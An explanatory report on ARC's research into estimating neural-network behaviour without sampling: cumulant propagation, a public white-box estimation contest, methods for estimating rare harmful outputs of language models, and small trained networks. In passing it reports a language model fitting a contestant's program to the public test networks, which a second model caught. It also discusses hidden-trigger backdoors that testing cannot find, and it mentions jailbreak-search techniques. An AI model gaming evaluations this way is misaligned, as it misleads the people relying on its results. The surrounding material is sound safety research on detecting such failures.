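Cumulant propagation with K = 2 estimates every term on the right. Wu and colleagues obtained the covariance between teacher and student by treating the two networks as halves of one larger network, with the same input to both halves and no connections between them.

They compared this with stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates the loss at each step from a small random batch of inputs. A batch of 36 inputs used about as many FLOPs as one mechanistic estimate. They trained the student for 256 steps with each method, tuning the step size separately for each.

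Mechanistic distillation worked, but it was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. One possible reason is that the algorithm has good guarantees only for random weights, and the student's weights become less random with every step. Another is that the two methods make different kinds of errors. A random batch gives a loss estimate that is noisy but correct on average, so errors from different steps tend to cancel. The mechanistic estimate has no noise, but it can be wrong in the same direction at every step, so training may push the weights towards settings where the estimate is too low.

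The test was also hard for cumulant propagation, which performs worst on narrow networks. Wu and colleagues chose a small teacher because much larger ones can be hard for a student to imitate by any method. Mechanistic training's slight disadvantage is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on wide networks.

Wu and colleagues credit a 2022 paper by Fischer and colleagues with training small models from their cumulants earlier, on data such as images of handwritten digits, using separate cumulants for each class of image. The 2022 paper concentrated on means and covariances. It shows that the approach is not limited to artificial Gaussian inputs, although Fischer and colleagues had to measure the images' cumulants from examples.

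For mechanistic training to work throughout a long training run, the estimator would have to remain accurate as the weights stop being random. ARC expects that particular high-order cumulants, which are negligible in a random network, could become important in a trained one. An algorithm that keeps every cumulant up to order K and drops the rest would miss them, and raising K enough to include them could require far too much computation. ARC proposes giving the algorithm advice that identifies which cumulants to track, and updating that advice slightly after each training step. It expects this to be much harder than handling random networks.

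## An open contest on random networks: when structure beats sampling and when it does not

Wu and colleagues had shown that cumulant propagation beats sampling on wide, shallow networks and loses on narrow, deep ones. In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd opened a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to find something better. A white-box method may use a model's weights as well as its outputs. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including plain sampling, so the contest also tested ARC's strong expectation that the best possible algorithms would avoid sampling entirely.

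### The rules

Each entry is a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and returns the average value of every neuron over Gaussian inputs. AIcrowd ranks entries by their mean squared error on the last hidden layer. It gets the correct averages from a sampling run with about 15,000 times the contestants' budget, according to its *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The organisers changed the shape of the network twice.

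| Round | Opened | Width | Hidden layers | FLOP budget per network | Depth ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 28 May | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 0.031 |
| Phase 1 | 18 June | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 0.125 |
| Phase 2 | 18 August | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 0.016 |

In every round, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, its estimate for that network counts as zero. The score is the error multiplied by the share of the budget used, or by 0.1 if the share is smaller than that, and lower scores are better. For example, an entry with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ that uses 60% of the budget scores 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Plain sampling gets the same score whether it uses a fifth of the budget or all of it, because halving the number of runs doubles the error and halves the multiplier.

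The grader runs each entry on the public leaderboard's 50 networks and on 50 hidden ones. To decide the prizes, AIcrowd said in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, it would re-run up to two entries per team on freshly generated networks and rank teams only on those results.

The prizes total $150,000, with $120,000 for scores and $30,000 for algorithmic ideas. The Alignment Research Center promised the $30,000 to the methods that most improved its understanding, preferring mechanistic ideas to heavy sampling and finely tuned constants (*Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, 2026).

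Phase 2 closed on 17 October, and a contestant's forum post gave 15 November as the date for announcing winners. As of early December 2026, neither organiser appears to have published final rankings or named prizewinners for either phase. AIcrowd's grader produced the available scores on the public networks, and contestants made all the other available measurements themselves and posted them on the forum.

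### Thirty-two layers

In the warm-up, the best entries appeared to be variants of third-order cumulant propagation (K = 3), combined with learned networks that used its estimates. With four times as many layers, other methods did better than cumulant propagation. The organisers wrote after Phase 1 that the best methods tended to be variations on sampling.

Most of the detail comes from *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a contestant's survey of write-ups that other contestants had posted. The survey omits many high-scoring teams because they did not publish write-ups.

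Several of the best published entries replaced random inputs with a carefully chosen set. The contest's networks have no biases, and ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for any positive c, so doubling an input doubles every neuron's value. A neuron's average value over Gaussian inputs is therefore its average over unit-length inputs in all directions, multiplied by the mean length of a Gaussian input. That mean length has an exact formula, so only the average over directions has to be estimated.

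A spherical design is a finite set of directions that gives the same average as the whole sphere for every polynomial up to some degree. In two dimensions, the four directions ±(1, 0) and ±(0, 1) give the correct average of 1/2 for x₁². They also give 1/2 for x₁⁴, but its true average around the circle is 3/8. Adding the four diagonal directions, where x₁⁴ is 1/4, corrects the average to 3/8.

In 256 dimensions, the contestants used 129 sets of perpendicular axes and took each axis in both directions, giving 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 directions. Any two axes from different sets have an inner product of ±1/16, so the sets are evenly spread. The average over these directions is exact for polynomials of degree up to 5. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) used this design and scored 4.2 times better than plain sampling.

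Although the design isn't random, it is still sampling in ARC's sense because it treats the outputs on 66,048 directions as representative of all the others. According to jamesrahenry, the contestant kaileh57 proved that, for an idealised, infinitely wide network, no other fixed set of up to 66,048 directions with non-negative weights can reduce the design's discrepancy, a measure of its expected error, by more than about 0.02%.

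Other entries used the weights to reduce the computation needed for sampling. Team SOX's program first roughly estimated the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's input. If the mean was more than three standard deviations below zero, the program set the neuron's output to zero. If the mean was more than three standard deviations above zero, the program treated the neuron as linear, because ReLU has almost no effect there. It used its samples on the remaining neurons.

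*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes one entry of each kind. The higher-scoring entry ran the spherical design and corrected the result with a mechanistic estimate. The program estimated the average outputs of layer 9 from cumulants and 90 fitted constants, then compared them with the averages from its own runs. The gap was mostly sampling error, so the program calculated what that error would become by the last layer and subtracted three-quarters of it. This reduced the final error by 17.6%, although it helped on only 34 of 50 networks.

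When Phase 1 ended, the top entry on the board was ednacob's, about which ednacob had published nothing. Its error was about a fifth of the published designs' error. jamesrahenry guesses from its score that it weights the directions differently for each network, which would avoid kaileh57's limit.

| Phase 1 method | Error (× 10⁻⁷) | Score (× 10⁻⁷) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, whole budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
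| Team SOX, sampling only the uncertain neurons | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| skye_nygaard, spherical design | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi, design with mechanistic correction | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Team Puffi, fully mechanistic | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| ednacob, method unknown | 0.4 | 0.2 |

### Why errors build up with depth

Cumulant propagation did badly in Phase 1 because its errors persist from layer to layer. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of the survey, reports measurements by hyojun_kwon showing that a small error in the estimated means at one layer causes an error of about the same size at the next.

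Errors from all 31 earlier layers reach the last layer because each layer roughly preserves their squared size on average. Multiplying a list of errors by random weights of variance 2/n doubles its squared size on average. A deep random ReLU network responds to most inputs in nearly the same way, so most neurons in its later layers are either almost always on or almost always off. ReLU therefore passes about half of the squared error unchanged and blocks the rest, which cancels the doubling.

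kwon also tested ARC's own third-order program at width 256. The gain from going to third order was 46-fold with four layers but only 1.3-fold with 32, where the program was also unstable. Its error grew by a factor of 3.1 from four layers to eight, then by 7.9, then by 11.8. Wu and colleagues had conjectured that the error is at most proportional to (L/n)³ for K = 3, which would allow a factor of 8 for each doubling. Team Puffi's measurements fit the conjecture better. They found that the error grew roughly as L^2.7 for K = 3 and as L^4.1 for K = 4.

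Contestants found it hard to improve the calculation by correcting its intermediate values. The errors made at different layers partly cancel, so removing one can increase the final error. When trim_qewas replaced the estimated variances in a tuned program with the true ones, the final error became 8.5 times larger. A cruder correction worked better. The contestant pscamillo multiplied the final estimates of a second-order method by 0.992, a constant that nobody has derived. This cut the squared error by a factor of about three, making the method as accurate as third-order propagation at this depth with about 1/500 of the computation.

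Team Puffi made the most progress on the mechanistic method. Its fully mechanistic entry recalculated the fourth-order cumulants at each layer from at most four patterns in the covariances, instead of carrying all of them forward. On 30 fresh networks, the entry's error was 77% lower than K = 3's and 48% lower than K = 4's, with about 1/200 of K = 4's computation. But its error was still eight times that of the spherical design.

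None of the write-ups in the survey describes a purely mechanistic entry that beat plain sampling. The best estimators based on means and covariances levelled off at a score of about 8.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse than sampling's 6.5 × 10⁻⁷. So no method the contestants published satisfies even the average-case version of the matching sampling principle on these networks at this budget.

Such a method may still exist. trim_qewas also gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, and found it would score 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, better than every published entry. So most of the difficulty is in keeping the means and covariances accurate through 32 layers, and six or seven weeks of public effort is a short time to solve that.

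### Wider and shallower

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) explains that the organisers made the network wider and shallower to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive, though they expected 16 layers to remain a challenge. The change reduced L/n by a factor of eight. If the conjectured formula is right, this reduces the relative error of third-order propagation by a factor of up to 8³ = 512, without changing that of sampling.

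*Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a mechanistic chain that had a mean squared error of 2.13 × 10⁻⁸ on the public networks, used a quarter of the budget and scored 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. By the same contestant's account, plain sampling scores about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ on networks of this shape, so the chain's score is around 220 times better. The chain's error is about 56 times smaller than sampling could reach with the whole budget, and the rest of the improvement comes from using a quarter as much computation.

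This compares the chain with plain sampling, not with the refined samplers of Phase 1. The best published Phase 1 sampler scored about seven times better than plain sampling. If that advantage carried over to the new shape, the chain would still be ahead by a factor of about 30.

Even simple methods beat sampling. ARC's example program for covariance propagation scored 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, three times better than sampling. An early blend of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling, described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷. Entries had to include the third-order cumulants to do much better than this.

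### Carrying third-order cumulants from every layer

The difficulty with third-order cumulants is that an estimator needs to remember far more of them than it uses. To get through a ReLU layer, 504aldo's chain uses only two kinds: κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zᵢ) for each neuron and κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ) for each pair. That is about a million numbers at width 1,024. But each of them depends on the cumulants of every triple of outputs from the layer before:

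κ(zᵢ, zᵢ, zⱼ) = Σ W_ia W_ib W_jc κ(x_a, x_b, x_c),

where the sum is over all a, b and c. There are about a billion such triples, and the estimator can't reconstruct them from the million numbers it used.

The chain therefore stores the triples indirectly, as a sum of sources. Each ReLU layer creates a new departure from a Gaussian, which becomes a source that the chain multiplies by the weights of every later layer. By the end of a 16-layer network there are 15 sources. According to 504aldo, leaving out even one made the error about four times larger, and keeping only the four most recent made it almost 50 times larger. A version with no sources, which kept only the two kinds of cumulant that ReLU uses, was about 45 times worse.

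The factorised algorithm from Wu and colleagues' paper tracks all of this, but it would need 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. 504aldo made four main changes to the algorithm.

1. Rearranging the algebra reduced the number of large matrix multiplications from about seven per source per layer to four, without changing the result.
2. A simple approximation replaced most of the fourth-order information. It takes the covariances between different neurons and multiplies them by one fitted number per layer. This halved the error, from 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, with no increase in computation.
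3. Older sources take up less space. After a source has passed through several layers, most of it lies in a few hundred of the 1,024 possible directions, so the chain stores it in compressed form. This reduced the computation from 48% of the budget to 37%.
4. Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations than the usual procedure, reduced it further to 25%.

Nobody has explained why the approximation in the second step works. Another contestant tested something similar in a different program and found an almost perfect fit at layer 1 but hardly any relation by layer 15. 504aldo replied that the two had measured different quantities, and corrected an error in the original description. Still, including the approximation clearly reduces the error on networks with known answers.

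The method fits its numbers on eight public networks and applies them to others. It runs no inputs through the network it is estimating, so it is still mechanistic in the sense that matters for deceptive models, though less so than a method derived entirely from the weights. Using numbers fitted on other networks makes little difference within a class of random networks, because eight members are a fair guide to the rest, but trained networks may differ from each other much more.

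On 10 September, 504aldo's entry was tenth of 139. The leader, marius_binner, had a slightly smaller error and used 16% of the budget, for a score about twice as good. 504aldo could not work out how the leaders did this and doubted that they used the same representation. The best Phase 2 entries probably depend heavily on structure, because they beat plain sampling by so much, but we won't know whether they avoid sampling until AIcrowd or the teams publish the winning methods.

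### The verdict depends on width, depth and budget

After Phase 1, jamesrahenry compared a simple analytic estimator with sampling on networks of seven depths and five widths. Both methods had the same FLOP budget, which allowed 2n sampling runs on a network of width n. The estimator did better on shallow networks and sampling did better on deep ones. The depth at which they did equally well increased with width.

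| Width | Depth at which sampling catches up |
|---|---|
| 64 | Below 24 |
| 128 | 24 |
| 256 | 32 |
| 512 | 32 to 48 |
| 1,024 | 48 or more |

The Phase 1 shape lies on the boundary. At width 256 and depth 32, the ratio of the two errors was 1.04 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.38). The Phase 2 shape is well inside the region where the analytic estimator has the lower error. The organisers' choice of shape therefore largely determined which family of methods would do well.

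The size of the budget matters as much. At width 256, sampling was allowed only 512 runs in the comparison but 65,000 in the contest, which makes sampling's squared error about 127 times smaller in the contest. An estimator that uses cumulants only up to a fixed order gains nothing from the extra computation. trim_qewas found the same effect in a program that blended the two kinds of estimate, where the best weight for the analytic part was zero at 64 times the contest's budget.

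The 200-fold result in Phase 2 is therefore good evidence that third-order propagation works at width 1,024 with 16 layers, and that ARC was right to expect large reductions in the compute it needs. It is weaker evidence for ARC's broader prediction about the best possible algorithms, because the organisers chose the network shape after seeing sampling win, and chose it to favour methods that use the network's structure. A stronger test would fix several shapes and budgets in advance, including some with L/n as large as in Phase 1, and require one method to match sampling on all of them.

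### How far to trust the scores

The 50 public networks in Phase 1 seem to have been unusually easy. The contestant keenanpepper compared them with AIcrowd's larger practice set. Only 0.19% of 20,000 random selections from it had an average error as low as the public 50. The harder networks missing from the public set accounted for about 36% of the total error in the larger one. Small differences between entries also mean little. When ely2sh rotated one spherical design into ten positions, the error on a single network varied by a factor of 2.9 to 5.4.

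Counting computation was nearly as hard as measuring error. Entries had to do their arithmetic through a library that counts FLOPs, and ARC warned at the start that people could cheat it. One contestant found that the library undercounted the FLOPs for a certain operation, which allowed roughly twice as many samples. The contestant reported the fault and declared the affected entry invalid. Corrections to the counting rules also changed scores. *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32* reports that one entry's score went from 9.97 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.77 × 10⁻⁶ after the organisers began counting twice as many FLOPs for high-precision numbers.

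The top two entries on the Phase 1 board had errors far lower than any published method could explain. Both entries disappeared when the organisers rescored the board in August, without a public explanation. In Phase 2, AIcrowd banned all computation outside the counting library, which it had previously allowed but counted against an entry. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026) says that the final re-run will use a fixed version of the library. Until then, a lead of a few per cent on the public board could easily be due to how the contest counts computation.

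Language models wrote much of the code. ARC encouraged this, partly because it wanted to see how far models could get by improving a clear numerical score. 504aldo reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote all of the estimator's code, while 504aldo chose the directions and ran the experiments. The write-up *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* credits Claude with the code, the experiments and the text. Another contestant, andrei_bulzan, edited no code by hand during the competition.

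The models also took shortcuts. The contestant violeta recorded that GPT 5.5 had fitted a program to the public test networks, which a second model discovered when checking the work. ARC was unsure at first whether it could learn anything general from entries written mainly by models. 504aldo's post suggests that it can, because 504aldo explains each step, lists 25 failed ideas with measurements, and labels the model's explanations that nobody had checked.

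Heavy use of the same few models also makes agreement between contestants less informative. Four teams built the same set of 66,048 directions, and several found that cumulant propagation failed in the same way at depth 32. The entries may resemble each other because similar models proposed similar ideas, as bulzan suggested, so this agreement is weaker evidence that contestants explored the alternatives well. The proof by kaileh57 supports the choice of directions regardless of who or what suggested them. No comparable proof shows that a mechanistic method must fail at depth 32, so contestants may agree there partly because their models didn't suggest other approaches.

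## Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The contest task was to estimate average activations, which sampling can do fairly well. But a catastrophe may be too rare to appear in any sample of practical size. Low probability estimation is the task of estimating how likely such an event is, given a model, an input distribution and a formal definition of the event. Even a tiny probability matters, because a rare event can become much more common if the inputs change, especially if an attacker chooses them.

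### Small transformers with known answers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested four methods on language models with one, two and four layers. (Gabriel Wu is not the Wilson Wu who led the later paper on random networks.) The models had learned to predict the next token of web text and Python code. The methods estimated the probability that a chosen token, such as "tree", would get the highest score of the 48,262 in the vocabulary. Wu and Hilton always took the top-scoring token as the output, so the only randomness was in the input.

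Each of the eight input distributions draws every token independently. One consists of hexadecimal characters, another of Spanish tokens, and a third of capital letters and punctuation after "He screamed:" or "She screamed:". Independence makes it easy to calculate the probability of any input, but the inputs don't look much like real text.

To get ground-truth probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked up to 256 tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model about 2¹⁶ (65,536) times. In that many random samples, even the most common of these tokens would appear less than once on average.

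The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens, because a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) puts the standard error for such a token at about 48%.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the change. Each sampled input x that triggers the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1, where p(x) is its probability under the original distribution and q(x) is its probability under the altered one. The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every triggering input a nonzero probability.

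Suppose the target token ranks first only if two positions in the input each hold a particular rare token, which happens independently at each position one time in 1,000. The event then has a probability of one in a million. If the altered distribution puts each rare token in place half the time, the target token ranks first in a quarter of the samples. Each of those samples has a weight of (0.001/0.5)² = 4 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is a quarter of that, or 10⁻⁶, which equals the true probability.

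The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton's Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) does it in small steps.

1. Draw a batch of 256 inputs, at first from the original distribution.
2. For every position i and every token x, use gradients to estimate how much the target's score would rise if x stood at i.
3. Average these estimates over the batch and earlier batches, giving recent ones more weight. Call the result sᵢ(x).
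4. Make the new probability of x at position i proportional to pᵢ(x) exp(sᵢ(x)/T). The temperature T controls how far the new distribution departs from the original.
5. Draw the next batch from the new distribution, add up its weighted hits, and return to step 2.

The final estimate is the average over 256 batches.

ITGIS treats each position separately, so it can miss tokens that matter only in combination, as when the target is the top output only if the last two tokens are the same. Wu and Hilton's other version, Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS), takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and accepting or rejecting each change by a rule that favours inputs with a high target score. Wu and Hilton adapted the way it chooses changes from a technique for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training.

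### Extrapolating from activations

The other two methods can estimate the probability even if the event never occurs in the samples. Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), a simple baseline, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then uses the curve to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) uses the model's last activations, a list of 512 numbers from which the model calculates every token's score.

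1. Run the model on n = 65,536 random inputs and record the activations.
2. Change coordinates so that the 512 numbers are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. Find the shortest vector in these coordinates that would make the target come top.
4. Split each recorded activation into a part a along that vector and a remainder b.
5. Pair every a with every b, and return the share of the n² pairs for which the target comes top.

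For example, suppose the target comes top when a and b contribute more than 10 in total, and three inputs give contributions of (5, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 6). The largest total is 7, so the target doesn't come top on any of the three inputs. But pairing each a contribution with each b contribution gives nine pairs, and one of them, the 5 from the first input and the 6 from the third, adds up to 11. The estimate is therefore 1/9 instead of 0.

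With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion pairs, enough to detect a one-in-a-billion event. For any given b, the values of a that make the target win form a single interval, so the program can sort the a's once and quickly count those in the interval instead of checking every pair.

QLD's advantage over plain sampling depends on how evenly the two parts, a and b, contribute to the event. Wu and Hilton calculated that, for independent Gaussian contributions and an event with probability 10⁻⁸, QLD needs about 10⁴ samples if a and b contribute equally. If a alone determines the outcome, QLD needs about 10⁸ samples, which is no better than plain sampling.

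QLD also assumes that a and b are independent, but the change of coordinates guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, its accuracy improved and then levelled off below that of importance sampling. They concluded that the independence assumption limited its accuracy.

### Which method won

Squared error would hardly register mistakes about tiny probabilities, so Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss. If r is the true probability divided by the estimate, the loss is

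r − ln r − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, compared with 1.4 for one ten times too high. Several methods often returned zero, which has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to the known probabilities of other tokens. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
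|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant guess represents plain sampling, which gives almost no information about events this rare. Importance sampling performed best at every model size. MHIS overtook ITGIS on the larger models, probably because combinations of tokens matter more in them.

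Even the best method was imprecise. Its loss of 1.48 equals that of an estimate about 11 times too high or 4 times too low. Results also varied greatly between distributions. On the four-layer model, MHIS had a loss of 0.55 on one distribution and 2.30 on another, where guessing a constant had a loss of 2.49.

The ranking depends partly on the adjustment, which nobody could make in practice because it requires knowing the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu scored the raw estimates on the same models, using a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned zero, while QLD's estimates tended to be too high.

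Parulekar and Liu also introduced GA-AMLS, which divides a rare event into less rare stages. It starts with activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones and keeps those in which the target comes closest to winning. It copies and perturbs these, then repeats the selection and perturbation until the target wins. Nine stages that each keep one activation in ten would give an estimate of 10⁻⁹.

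When the loss treated overestimates and underestimates about equally, GA-AMLS beat every other method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates heavily, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating the probability of a catastrophe is safer than underestimating it, so QLD looks better than the 2024 ranking suggests. However, both methods may count activations that no real input can produce.

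### Triggers that nobody can construct

Importance sampling returns a positive estimate only if it finds an input that triggers the event, so it is at least as hard as red-teaming. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, which is 256 bits long. No feasible search would find an input that produces a particular hash, but treating the function as random gives a probability estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

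The same distinction applies when developers train a model to lower the estimated probability of a rare output. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training on the triggering inputs that the sampling has found. Training against an extrapolation method's estimate could in principle remove a failure that nobody has triggered.

Hilton described how this might work for the model that waits for 2032. Suppose three neurons each respond to a different detail of a news article, and the model misbehaves only when all three fire. Testers may be unable to write an article that makes all three fire. An estimator based on how the neurons combine could still work out what would happen if they did. It might even work for a distribution that nobody can sample from, such as "all inputs that hash to a long string of zeros".

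QLD falls far short of this. It uses only the last layer and recombines what ordinary samples contain. If a trigger moved the activations in a direction in which they never vary on ordinary inputs, no recombination would reproduce the effect. Learning the typical activations from samples also seems to break ARC's later rule for mechanistic estimators. Hilton said black-box methods were ahead, and that the methods ARC hopes for would make much more use of the intermediate layers. The case for extrapolation therefore rests on examples like the hash function. Wu and Hilton's experiments included no trigger designed to defeat a search.

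### The tails of random networks

ARC then studied random networks, where an estimator can follow every layer. Wu and colleagues tested cumulant propagation on rare events by replacing the last ReLU with a function that returns 1 if its input z is above 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability that z exceeds 3, and the algorithm can treat the threshold as another activation function.

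By that point the algorithm has estimates of z's mean μ, standard deviation σ and third cumulant κ₃. Let u = (3 − μ)/σ, the number of standard deviations from the mean to the threshold. With the same leading correction as for ReLU, the estimate is

1 − Φ(u) + (κ₃/6σ³)(u² − 1)φ(u),

where φ and Φ are again the height of the bell curve and the area to its left.

Suppose μ is −0.6 and σ is 0.9, so that u is 4. The Gaussian part of the formula gives 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. If κ₃/σ³ is 0.05, a slight skew that would be hard to see on a graph, the correction adds 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ and raises the estimate by about half. An error in the third cumulant that hardly affects an average can therefore greatly change the estimate of a tail probability.

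Wu and colleagues used networks of width 256 with four hidden layers, and tracked cumulants up to the third order. Their method took about as much computation as running the network N = 5,695 times. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, or about two in a million. At that probability, plain sampling with N runs would have a relative error of about 1,000%, and would need roughly 1,100 times as many runs to reach 30%. The method outperformed sampling and three other baselines until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. ARC says only that the method "sometimes" achieves the 30% error, and the test covered 205 random networks of a single shape.

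The formula also shows why such estimates become unreliable further into the tail. At six standard deviations, the same lopsidedness gives a correction 1.8 times as large as the Gaussian estimate, so lopsidedness in the other direction would make the estimated probability negative.

### Rare answers from larger models

Wu and Hilton drew random inputs and took the model's most likely output. Researchers studying larger models, such as commercial chatbots, have mostly fixed the input instead and estimated how often a randomly sampled answer would be harmful.

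Angell and colleagues, who found rare harmful answers in five open models by sampling, also found a way to estimate the probability of such answers with fewer samples. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding to its internal activations a vector that makes refusals less likely. They sample answers from this version and weight each one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the version that produced it. To keep these weights from becoming extreme, they can mix the two models or switch back to the original after the first few tokens. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

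A small rewording of a question could change the estimated probability enormously. For one harmful question to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 1.5 × 10⁻³ when another model rephrased it. Only the second figure is large enough to check by sampling. A tiny estimate for one wording therefore gives little reassurance about other wordings.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the probability of rare outputs without altering the model. Their method pauses partway through many answers and groups the unfinished ones by how likely they look to become harmful. It copies answers in groups that have few, drops some from groups that have many, and adjusts the answers' weights so that the estimate is correct on average. In a test on a 33-million-parameter story-writing model, with an event of probability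 about 10⁻⁵, the best version was about twice as efficient as plain sampling. A version that grouped answers only by how harmful they already looked was less efficient than plain sampling.

They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but the events they report had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. Plain sampling with the same number of answers, 1,024, would have found about 3 to 39 examples. This is evidence that the method runs on a larger model, but not that it can handle very rare events there. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which proposes general tools for estimating and exploring rare events, calls the field "still in its infancy".

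### Forecasting from the worst test results

A developer who can see only a model's outputs can also extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, did this for Anthropic's Claude models. They measured each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a particular harmful output, and studied how the highest such probability grows with the number of queries.

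The method converts each elicitation probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and takes the ten highest scores in the test. It fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least that high, then extends the line. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁵. The straight line implies that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 5/6, so the forecast is about 7 × 10⁻⁵ for the worst of 10,000 queries and 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the worst of 100,000.

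Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Over a wider range of test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because calculating it takes little computation. Angell and colleagues later used their estimates for harmful answers in general to make a similar forecast.

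The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a sample. It holds if the scores have a Gumbel tail, one of the theory's standard shapes, and if the ten highest scores already belong to that tail. The forecast also assumes that deployment queries come from the same distribution as test queries. Cumulant propagation instead assumes that the tail belongs to a distribution with only small, low-order departures from a Gaussian, as in a wide random network.

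A hidden trigger would violate both sets of assumptions. In the 2032 example, the ten worst test queries would reflect the model's ordinary mistakes, so the line through them would contain no information about the trigger. Low-order cumulants would barely reflect it either. If a neuron outputs 10 on one input in a billion and 0 otherwise, it adds only about 10⁻⁷ to the variance of a sum and 10⁻⁶ to its third cumulant. A third-order estimate of the chance of a large output could therefore be practically zero when the true value is 10⁻⁹. Adding more harmless test queries would not help Jones and colleagues' method. An estimator that reads the weights has a better chance, because the mechanism behind the trigger must be somewhere in them, but it would need a way to choose which high-order cumulants to track.

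## Small trained networks that resist full understanding

The contest's networks had random weights, and Wu and Hilton's methods for trained transformers made little use of the models' internal structure. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, few enough for a person to read every weight. Some are transformers, and others are recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and reuse the same weights at each step. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a network with 432 parameters but did not fully understand it.

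### Finding the second-largest number

AlgZoo has four families of networks, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on recurrent networks that report the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For the sequence 0.5, 1.2, 0.3, the right answer is the first position.

A network in this family has d hidden neurons, whose values form a list h that starts at zero. For each input x in turn, it replaces h with

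ReLU(Ah + bx),

where A is a d × d grid of weights and b is a list of d weights. After n inputs it multiplies h by a third set of weights, C, to get a score for each of the n positions. The position with the highest score is its answer. This makes d² + d + nd parameters in total.

ARC wants to explain why these networks are accurate on independent Gaussian inputs. It counts a mechanistic estimate of a network's accuracy as an explanation, and judges the estimate by its error for a given amount of compute and by surprise accounting. For three of the networks, ARC built a more accurate version by hand.

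| Parameters | Neurons | Sequence length | Accuracy | Accuracy of handmade version | ARC's mechanistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% | 100% | Much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% | 99.99% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% | 99% (22 neurons) | None that competes with sampling |

### Ten parameters and forty bits

With only two inputs, x₀ and x₁, the second-largest number is the smaller one. After the first input, the neurons in ARC's handmade network hold ReLU(x₀) and ReLU(−x₀), whose difference is x₀. After the second, they hold ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). The network's final scores are x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second, so it always picks the smaller number.

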